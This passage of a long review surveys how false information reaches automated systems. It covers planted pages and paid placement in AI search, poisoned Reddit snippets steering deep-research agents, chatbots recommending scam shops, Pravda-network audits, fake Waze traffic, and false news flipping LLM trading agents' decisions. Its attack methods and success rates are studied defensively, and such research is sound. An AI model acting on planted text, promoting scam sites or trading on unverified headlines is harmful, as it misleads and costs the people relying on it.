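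Competition from other pages can't fully explain the difference, because the keyboard was just as new to the web as the protocol and did much worse. Perhaps a question about keyboards brings up many real keyboards, while a question about the Cactus Gravity Protocol brings up nothing else. Liu and colleagues varied the subject, the competition and the type of question together, so they couldn't isolate a cause.

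AI search can also cite a page without passing its claim on to the reader. Perplexity cited the articles on the concept in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker.

### Choosing the site matters more than posting often

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a soymilk stall, a toy and a theme park. They published one article per topic on each of three sites and asked all ten services three questions a day about each topic for a week. Nine of the ten topics produced a citation or a marker. The exception was an aroma storage box, apparently because the services misread its name and searched for something else. Over the week, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a planted page and 28.8% repeated a marker. The figure to compare with these rates is the 39% estimate for the first concept, not the 62.9%.

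In another experiment, the researchers wrote a pair of matched articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They put one article on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they cited rarely or never. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts to get any result. A self-hosted WordPress blog got no citation within a week, even with 40 posts.

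Publishing more articles on a favoured site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. On the Chinese portal Sohu, one article produced 24 citations and 20 articles produced 128. The invented topic was different for each number of articles, so part of the increase may be due to the topics. Still, someone with a free account on the right site seems much better placed to be cited than someone who builds a network of new websites.

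### Fourteen dollars for a citation

Companies already sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means publishing content so that AI search cites or repeats it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as rewriting a product page so that the specifications are easy to quote. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight of them in the Chinese market. Advertised entry prices among the English-language providers ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Providers offer to monitor AI services' answers about a client and to write suitable content, and some also place it on several platforms.

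The researchers bought one provider's cheapest option for $14. They posed as scientists promoting a new publication on PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had put 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers.

This was a single purchase, and the researchers verified its effect on only one service. It shows that someone can buy a citation cheaply, but not how often such purchases work. The topic also had no competition. Getting ChatGPT to recommend one hotel ahead of every other hotel in Paris would be much harder.

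The purchase does show why paid placement is hard to detect. The answer links to a Sohu article but doesn't show who paid for it or who owns the account. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and pages that services cite unusually soon after publication. None of these is proof, since an honest press release can look the same.

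### Citations that outlive the page

After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell but continued. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on the last day, and several other services occasionally cited them too. Yuanbao and Doubao also cited the deleted keyboard articles, although most of the keyboard citations before the deletion had come from Qwen.

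The likely causes are stored copies and indexes that the services hadn't yet refreshed. A reader who follows such a citation will find a dead link. Four days is too short to tell how long this lasts.

For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided health, finance and politics, so their rates may not carry over to the subjects where errors do the most damage. Those subjects usually have more competing pages, but also people with more to gain from steering the answers. The researchers used 120 questions of their own because the services don't publish what people ask. The exact rates from spring 2026 may also have changed as the services updated. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that a publisher can reliably steer any answer it likes. They didn't measure whether readers believed the planted claims, though *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that summaries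 in search results affect opinions.

### Thirteen words in a popular thread

An attacker can add a sentence to a page that AI search services already read, rather than trying to get a new page noticed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this attack on deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations.

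So many searches might seem to offer protection, since one bad page should be lost among dozens of good ones. But the searches often return the same pages. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a page's recurrence,

ρ(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ the agent retrieves page u for question i ]

which is the share of n questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves the page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products, so that video had a recurrence of 1. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, pages that users can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. An attacker can therefore pick a page that keeps returning without knowing what anyone will ask.

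As with a private index, the system must first retrieve the planted text and then use it. Zhang and colleagues added as few as 13 words to the snippet that a search engine shows for one page. The search returned the altered snippet in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned what it promoted. Multiplying the ranges gives between 22% and 39% of all runs, although the paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of all reports that cite the planted text. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit thread about food in Austin led the agent to call a nonexistent Mexican restaurant "highly recommended". The method also worked when the agent read whole threads, where the planted text was at most 4% of the content. When the agent received the planted text this way, 30–53% of reports mentioned the promoted name.

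Zhang and colleagues' software swapped in the altered text as it travelled to the agent, so none of it was posted on the web. The experiment therefore measures what an agent does with a planted comment, but not whether moderators would delete the comment first or whether the search engine would choose those 13 words for its snippet. Leaving out moderation matters because Reddit was among the strictest of the 22 platforms in Liu and colleagues' tests. However, one friendly sentence about a restaurant is much harder for a moderator to spot than an advertisement.

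OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents search on the companies' own servers, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on them. However, they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research went to pages written by users, so that agent is at least exposed to the attack.

After early press coverage of the study, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements realized that somebody was targeting it and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 risky questions about supplements through their simulation. Poisoning one page made the agent recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. That is well below the rate for restaurants, but taking an unknown substance can do much more harm than eating at a bad restaurant.

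### Scam shops in shopping answers

AI answers to shopping questions offer evidence from real websites. In November 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about some 151 brands, with questions such as which websites sell a brand or whether it ships abroad. The Verge reported the results, and *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes them. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the sample size as 6,795 answers.

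Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, sold imitations or used the name of a retailer that had closed. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

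Podqi measured what the chatbots displayed but didn't count how many people lost money. It's also unclear whether the scammers were targeting AI search, since a fake shop built to fool Google may end up in a chatbot's answer anyway, though their intent makes little difference to the shopper.

The risk was highest for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. A small brand may have no regional site, and then an impostor's page can be the best match for the question. Futurism recounts a similar case that the scam-checking service Ask Silver described to The Guardian. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, which left it without an official website. Shoppers kept looking for one, and ChatGPT recommended a fake site when asked for the brand's popular bags.

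Customer-service phone numbers are vulnerable for the same reason. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* lists them among scammers' prime targets, along with roadside help and account recovery. This is a warning rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because people look up such numbers in a hurry, they can't tell a false number by looking at it, and whoever answers can ask for card details straight away.

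### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI search. It republishes material in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and writes nothing of its own. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) describes a dataset from the Finnish company CheckFirst that holds more than 15 million of the network's articles, from 88 websites in 47 languages. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea that French investigators had linked to the network.

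The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued in February 2025 that the network was probably designed to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on 15 false stories from the network and found that 33% of the answers repeated them. Axios covered the results in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and the AI Incident Database lists all ten chatbots.

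In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of prompts, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to reject it. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

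Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to data voids, subjects on which so little is published that a few pages determine what a search returns. Their results fit this explanation well. Three of their questions were about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard and led to 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five included details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and led to 20 citations in 160 answers.

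Citing Pravda and supporting false claims were largely separate problems. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of the 34 citations came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used Pravda to support a claim. But about a third of the others presented the network as one side of conflicting reports, which made it seem more credible than it is.

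Some later audits found rates close to these, and others found much higher ones. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization outside the Pravda network. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

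In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, here meaning claims that Russia-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of its answers, but that figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it), and Claude did so in about 20% (28% of those that repeated it).

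*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for those based on ordinary news.

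| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | From ten chatbots | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
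| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, 20–34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with it |

The table can't be read as a trend. NewsGuard got 33% and Alyukov and colleagues got 5%, though they tested many of the same products within weeks of each other, so the choice of questions and the rules for counting must explain most of the gap. Chance also affects the results. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact.

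The audits also contradict each other less than they appear to, because a chatbot can be fairly reliable on the war in Ukraine in general but very unreliable about one village. If, for illustration, one in 50 questions about Ukraine fell into a data void and a model repeated the claim in 70% of those cases, this would add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate at which it repeats such claims.

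A low success rate doesn't settle whether anyone is feeding the chatbots on purpose, because a deliberate campaign can mostly fail. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. This is reasonable, but a network that publishes 15 million articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. Liu and colleagues in effect created a data void by inventing a concept, then filled it themselves. Data voids can therefore explain how a false page gets into an answer even when someone put the page there deliberately.

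None of these audits cleanly separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. Counting links isn't enough to tell them apart, because GDI saw Claude use one form of search that produced no citations. For most users, the evidence supports moderate concern about search and, so far, little concern about grooming through training data. Journalists and analysts who ask about obscure events have more reason to worry.

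### What the services have changed

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services. Six, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and indicated they would consider it in future development. According to InternetUA, OpenAI responded to the Demos audit by saying that ChatGPT filters harmful content and that the company is working to detect covert influence campaigns, while Mistral said it keeps improving its own detection. Neither statement included figures showing that these efforts have an effect.

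Reddit recently began asking accounts it suspects are automated to verify that a human runs them, according to Tom's Guide. This should make mass posting harder, but it does little to stop a person from writing one misleading comment by hand.

Researchers have tested some possible defences. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse, as expected for questions such as where to eat in Austin, where users' opinions are useful. Filters for unnatural text failed because the planted sentences read more smoothly than real comments.

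GDI tested Claude with and without an exclusion list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 and 13 out of 34, but these numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction. When sites are blocked, the model may still find the same claim elsewhere. This is especially likely with the Pravda network, since every article on it is copied from another source.

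## How maps and live feeds are manipulated

A planted web page has no effect on AI search until a service finds it. Traffic maps and news feeds pass on new reports within minutes, so false ones take effect sooner and there is less time to catch them.

### From drivers' reports to map entries

Waze, the navigation app that Google bought in 2013, builds its traffic map from its users' phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, worked out how by sending it fake reports about empty roads in the early hours of the morning. At the time, a report went through four stages:

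1. Waze collected each phone's position about every two minutes, along with drivers' reports of accidents, closures and police.
2. It matched reports to places and merged those of the same type at the same spot into one event.
3. Passing drivers voted. They could thank the reporter or mark the event as "not there", and two "not there" votes in a row deleted it.
4. The published event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Google Maps also displayed it, with a delay of about two minutes and no further check.

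Attackers could submit false reports to Waze because it couldn't verify a phone's reported location, or even that the report came from a phone. They could also win the vote on a false report by using more fake cars to thank the one that sent it.

Waze detected traffic jams from the speed of the cars. When some were fast and others slow, Wang and colleagues found that it estimated the speed of traffic as roughly

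S = (v₁n₁ + v̄n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, v₁ is the larger group's speed and v̄ is the average speed of all the cars. On a highway, the map showed a jam when the estimate fell below 40 mph. Take five real cars at 65 mph and a growing number of fake ones at 10 mph.

| Fake cars | Plain average | Waze's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 mph | 61 mph |
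| 4 | 41 mph | 54 mph |
| 6 | 35 mph | 21 mph |
| 8 | 31 mph | 18 mph |

The formula protects drivers well against a few false reports, but it gives whoever sends the majority of reports more influence than a plain average would. On an empty road, a single fake car was enough to create a false jam in Waze. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, and Waze sent drivers on a detour if that now looked faster.

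A majority also took little computing power to create. Wang and colleagues replaced phones with small programs that imitated the app, and ran 1,000 fake cars on one ordinary server using 2% of its processor. When they simulated slow driving along a Texas highway, a jam appeared on the map within five minutes and stayed for the whole hour of the test. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert later did something similar with real phones, pulling 99 of them through the streets in a handcart until Google Maps showed heavy traffic.

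The Waze tests are about ten years old, and the company may have changed its rules since. But any service that shows traffic jams within minutes has to act on reports from people it knows little about.

### False updates to shared road maps

HD maps can go through the same stages when an operator updates them with data from many vehicles. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) lists two ways to attack such a service: invent many drivers with false positions, or alter a real car's message on its way to the server. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) adds a third, in which a fleet of vehicles all send false data about the same area.

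These are descriptions of what could happen, and measured success rates for attacks on HD map updates are hard to find. The Waze results are a poor guide to those rates, because a fake traffic jam needs only a position and a speed, while a false lane has to fit the surrounding map to within centimetres. If an operator accepts data only from its own cars, the attacker also has to break into a car or its connection. Waymo's mapping team also checks some of the changes its cars report.

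Quiet roads are probably the most vulnerable. If an operator merges the last ten drives along a street and only two cars pass each day, six false uploads would outnumber the genuine ones. The error could then stay in the map until enough genuine uploads had come in or a person noticed it.

### Deceiving the cameras instead

A car that draws its own map as it drives doesn't depend on a shared source, so an attacker has to deceive its sensors. Lou and colleagues found a weakness in two neural networks that draw such maps: they tend to draw the left and right edges of a road as if they matched. At a fork where one edge turns off and the other runs straight, the networks sometimes drew both edges straight. Even without an attack, one network made this kind of mistake in 60 of 100 scenes where the two edges differed.

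An attacker can trigger the mistake with a flashlight or a printed pattern at the roadside. A flashlight at a random spot barely changed the map, but well-placed attacks removed turns from the car's map and made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable. Other attacks made the road edge appear to turn too early, and up to 27% of the planned paths then hit the real edge. Lou and colleagues also give 27% as the increase in unsafe paths, so the exact rate is unclear. They reproduced the false maps with a real test car at five places.

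People could notice a flashlight. *TwinIR* (2026) describes a version of the attack that uses near-infrared light, which cameras can pick up but people can't see.

| Attack | Who gets the false information | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cars in a traffic app | Users whose routes pass the road | About half an hour, longer if the fake cars keep coming |
| False upload to a shared HD map | Every vehicle that loads that part of the map | Until the operator corrects it |
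| Light or pattern at the roadside | Vehicles that can see it | While it is there |

An attacker could also combine these attacks. If cars upload the maps they make, a light left at a fork for a week would cause the same error in many uncompromised cars, and a service that merges their maps might treat the matching errors as confirmation. Lou and colleagues tested only individual cars, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

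### The false Associated Press post

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes and had fully recovered by 1:18 pm, ten minutes after the post, according to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*. Miedema's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* reports that the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

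There is limited evidence that automated trading caused the crash, although people in the market blamed it. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports an analysis by Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the post, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He therefore thought people made the first trades and programs joined in once prices were falling. CNBC, however, quoted in ITIF's *Robo Trades Distort Markets Impact on Investor Confidence* (2013), said prices fell too quickly for people to have read the post and decided what to do. CNBC's unnamed source at a trading firm said computers caused the crash by cancelling their offers to buy, rather than by starting trades.

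The two accounts differ on whether people or programs reacted to the post first, but in both, programs contributed to the fall. A week later, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said that high-speed traders had "likely" made money both as prices fell and as they rose again (Chilton (2013), in *Meltdown Moments*), but he did not say what had caused the fall. Automated trading probably sped it up, but nobody has shown that news-reading software caused it.

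Checking the post against a second source would have stopped a program that traded on the news, but not one that followed only the price.

### An old bankruptcy story with a new date

A false report can also spread without an attacker. In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy. In September 2008 the article appeared on the website of a Florida newspaper, apparently without a date. A Google program found it and added it to Google News, which gave it the current date, according to The Register (2008).

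Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened on 8 September:

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 am | An employee of a financial information firm finds the story and sends a summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 11:00 am | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:07 am | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
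| 11:16 am | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Trading halted |
| 12:30 pm | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At their lowest, the shares were down 76% from the previous close. They ended the day down 11.2%, although by then anyone could find out that the story was false. Carvalho and colleagues used the movements of the stock market, other airlines' shares and the oil price to estimate what the price would have been without the false report. The shares returned to that level only on the seventh day. Four other large American airlines fell by 26 to 32% at their lowest that morning, and their shares also took days to recover. Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations for the slow recovery and found no support for any of them.

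Software clearly helped spread the story, because a program indexed it and made it look new. A person then picked it out and passed it on. It isn't clear from these events whether people or programs sold the shares, but either could have used the share price in the article as a clue that the story was old. The article put United's shares at 97 cents, when they were trading at about $12.

### Language models that trade on the news

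In 2013, trading programs mostly scored individual words as good or bad news. A language model can read a whole report and decide what to buy or sell, and some American brokers now let customers connect agents built on such models to their accounts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily false news changes these agents' decisions.

The main agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. It received real market data for one of 15 American stocks and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena then added a short false text and counted the attack as successful if the decision or the number of shares changed. Without an attack, the decision never changed in 150 repeated runs, so chance can't explain the results.

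False market information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for texts that tried to give the agent new instructions. A model can reject a command to ignore its trading rules, but those rules require it to act on news. Two messages of about 30 words changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. One announced that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated.

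The arrest story's wording mattered as much as its claim. In a test on one stock, removing either the named source or the urgent tone cut the story's success rate from 100% to 0%. Such messages are hard to filter because real breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent.

Even when Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed, the false story still succeeded every time. However, the extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false story, as reports from the company or other journalists soon would in practice.

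Larger models resisted some attacks. Invented price indicators had no effect on GPT-4o, which could compare them with its own market data. The two false stories succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o and 43% against GPT-5. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is not a defence, because five strong attacks had an overall success rate of 45% against GPT-5, about the same as against GPT-4o. That seems too pessimistic about false stories, though a 43% success rate would still be far too high for an agent with access to someone's savings.

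Labeling the false text as adversarial can also make a model look safer than it is. Most of the tests included such a label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision with the label present, but it changed its decision in 46% of runs when similar stories appeared as ordinary headlines.

The attacks had a clearer effect on the agent's decisions than on its returns, which also depended on later market prices. A successful attack typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. But when Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices, a single false message changed the final balance very little on average. Repeated false good news even left the agent $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one stock rose sharply.

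Wang and Saxena warn that one post could lead many agents to make the same trade at once. A thousand agents like theirs would place about $16 million of orders, which could move the price of a thinly traded stock. They calculated this risk from a single agent's trades rather than testing it in a market.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured trading agents' returns over a month of replayed prices for about 100 stocks. An agent free to choose its own tools earned 11.59% with real news, 7.81% without news and 5.26% when they added false news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with false news, and its largest loss along the way was 1%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps limited the damage. But this agent had only 27% of its money invested on average, so some of its stability may have come from trading less.

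### A bet on one map entry

Money can also depend directly on a single map entry. In November 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Under the rules quoted in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer would be yes if the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, shaded any part of one road junction red on its map.

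Someone at ISW made that change, Polymarket paid out, and the shading then disappeared. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and said it was made on the night of 15 to 16 November and was gone before the next day's work began. ISW did not mention the bet, and nobody has publicly established the editor's motive. ISW now displays a note while staff are editing the map, so readers can tell a draft from the final version.

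### Slowing false reports down

Limiting how much each device can contribute protects a traffic service only if fake devices are hard to create. Wang and colleagues could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day with one program. They therefore proposed that the service occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and a phone in a nearby car repeat it. At highway speeds, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were within 80 m of each other. Each successful exchange links the two accounts. Fake cars have no radio, so they can link to real users only through the attacker's own phones. The service can then discount a large group of accounts connected to the rest by only a few links.

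The method would at first give little weight to reports from honest new users. A driver who has just installed the app has no links, and may need weeks to get any on rural roads. The method also wouldn't expose Weckert's phones, which were real and close to other people. A service could instead count phones that move together as one vehicle. This would lose little accuracy, since a full bus is also one vehicle.

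Requiring several reports before publishing an event delays its publication. Suppose 20 users an hour pass an accident and a quarter of them report it. The first report arrives after 12 minutes on average and the third after 36. On a road with two users an hour, the third arrives after six hours on average, by which time the accident has probably been cleared. An attacker with three accounts can send three reports at once, so requiring three reports may delay true reports more than false ones unless the service also makes fake accounts hard to create.

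Several news outlets may repeat one mistaken source, just as several planted documents in a retrieval index can win a vote. Wang and Saxena also tested teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time when the agents debated as equals, but only 9% of the time when three analysts read the same feed from different angles and reported to a separate trader. This arrangement looks promising, but it requires more model calls before each trade, and all three analysts still depend on the same feed.

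Few traders would choose to wait, though waiting would have worked well in 2013, when prices recovered within ten minutes. Suppose 99 of 100 alarming headlines are true, and waiting costs a trader 2% when the news is true and saves 10% when it is false. Over 100 headlines, waiting costs 198% of one position and saves 10%. A trading halt avoids this problem because it makes everyone wait, so nobody loses by being more careful than the others. In the United case, the halt came seven minutes after the price had reached its low.

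Plausibility checks can be much faster. Software could have compared the 97-cent share price in the United story with the current price, or flagged 1,000 cars on an empty Texas road in the middle of the night. A car that draws its own map can compare it with a stored one and slow down if a turn is missing. But these checks need something to compare the report with, and a false story about an arrest doesn't contradict any price data. A strict check would also reject real but unexpected events, such as a sudden bridge closure.

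An operator can also limit what the system does with a report it hasn't confirmed. Wang and Saxena suggest capping how much an agent can change its position in one decision. In their tests, a false headline moved $16,000. With a cap of $2,000, it would move an eighth of that, and the agent could trade the rest after a second source confirms the news. If the news is true, the agent makes most of its trade late and probably at a worse price.

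## When an update to the source changes the system's behaviour

A source can also change a system's behaviour when every new entry is true and none was planted. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described this problem at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They call an input an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time while another system relies on it. The input may come from a model or lookup table that updates itself, or another team may own it and improve it at any time. Engineers have good tools for listing the code a program depends on, but far fewer for listing the data.

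Correcting an error in the source can make the system less accurate. Suppose a supplier's traffic speeds are 10% too high, and a route planner trained on them has learned to scale them down. If the supplier corrects the error, the planner still scales the speeds down, so they are now about 9% too low. The supplier's own tests would show only that the data had improved.

### The safety warning in third place

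A RAG system can fail this way even if it has learned no such adjustment. For example, a shop's assistant might pass the three highest-scoring documents to its model. A customer asks how to clean a coffee machine shortly after an employee has added an accurate page about ordering spare filters.

| Document | Score | Place before the update | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning instructions | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
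| List of suitable cleaning products | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| New page about spare filters | 0.795 | | 3 |
| Warning to unplug the machine and let it cool | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |

The model no longer receives the warning, so it will probably leave it out of its answer. The warning is still in the index, and nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the code. A test of whether the cleaning steps are correct still passes.

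Any new page that scores above 0.79 for this question has the same effect. If each new page has a chance q of doing so, the warning stays in the top three after n additions with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, the warning has a 61% chance of still being in the top three after 5,000 new pages. Passing four documents to the model instead of three would include the warning this time, but only until another page outranks it.

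*SAG* (2026) measured this crowding out by testing retrieval as a collection grew from a quarter of its final size to its full size. The share of needed passages that reached the top five results fell from 76.8% to 74.8% on Natural Questions, and from 87.9% to 82.6% on questions that need several passages. On the questions that need several passages, a competing method fell from 69.2% to 60.3%. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), adding 900,000 long educational articles to a collection of 100,000 documents lowered the accuracy of every search agent tested, in the best case from 84% to 79%.

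In the coffee machine example, new content changed the ranking. An update can also change which documents the system can reach, or how its code reads them. An operator who notices a changed answer has to find out which of these happened, because rebuilding the index won't help if a search company has stopped providing most of its results.

### Correct facts that change the answers

Vietnam redrew its provinces and communes in 2025, which changed many addresses. *ViAdminShift* (2026) used this reform to test how language models handle a real and correct update. Given only a passage written after the reform, seven small models answered 71–98% of the questions correctly, and 2–19% of their answers were outdated. When they also received an old passage, 14–30% of their answers were outdated. Adding the date of each passage recovered at most four percentage points.

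The form of the text also mattered. On 220 questions where the new fact came in a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one in a templated sentence, the small models gave outdated answers 32–62% of the time. Five other models already knew about the reform and mostly avoided the mistake. Models can't already know about a change that happened after their training, so an operator who adds a correct page should also remove the page it replaces or mark it as outdated.

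*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) tested a wider range of edits. It checked whether each answer responded to an edit as it should, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Reformatting an irrelevant document should leave the answer unchanged, changing a fact should change it, and removing the evidence should make the system reply that it doesn't know. In more than 28,000 tests on five datasets, the systems broke these expectations 4.9–10.2% of the time. The edits included garbled text and contradictory passages as well as ordinary updates, so these rates don't measure how often a typical edit to a company's documents causes a failure.

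### A better ranking that loses old answers

An operator can also change the search method without changing the documents. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, compared a standard keyword search with three newer methods. They counted a search as successful if its top ten results included a passage that human judges had marked as relevant. Each newer method succeeded on more questions overall than the keyword search, but failed on some where the keyword search had succeeded. These are the results for one of them, E5, which compares embeddings.

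| Questions | Keyword search succeeded | Gained with E5 | Lost with E5 | Share of old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (3,452) | 1,600 | 1,422 | 63 | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA (7,405) | 6,484 | 745 | 156 | 2.4% |
| FiQA, on finance (648) | 306 | 165 | 38 | 12.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the totals would approve all three upgrades. The losses are larger when the system passes on fewer documents. When it passed on only the top passage, the three methods lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the keyword search's successes. Some of these losses may not be real, because a new method can return a good passage that nobody has judged.

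Merging the old and new rankings reduced E5's losses on Natural Questions from 63 to 12. It also reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997, so the operator would give up many improvements to protect 51 old answers. That can be worthwhile if the old answers include safety warnings.

### How Google's own changes may have misled Google Flu Trends

A change to ranking or to a search page can also alter a source indirectly by changing what people do. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from how often people searched for 45 terms. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system was predicting more than twice the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated from laboratory reports. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the system's estimates had been too high in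 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011.

"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's search engine may have caused errors in Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might now click through to a search about flu treatments, which Flu Trends would count as a sign of flu. Searches about treating flu, and about telling it apart from a cold, tracked the errors closely.

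This is good circumstantial evidence, but Lazer and colleagues couldn't test it directly because Google had never published the 45 terms. Flu Trends also had other weaknesses. Google built the first version by searching 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points, which was bound to pick up some coincidences. That version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. News coverage of a bad flu season may have contributed to the errors in early 2013, but it can't explain errors that lasted two years.

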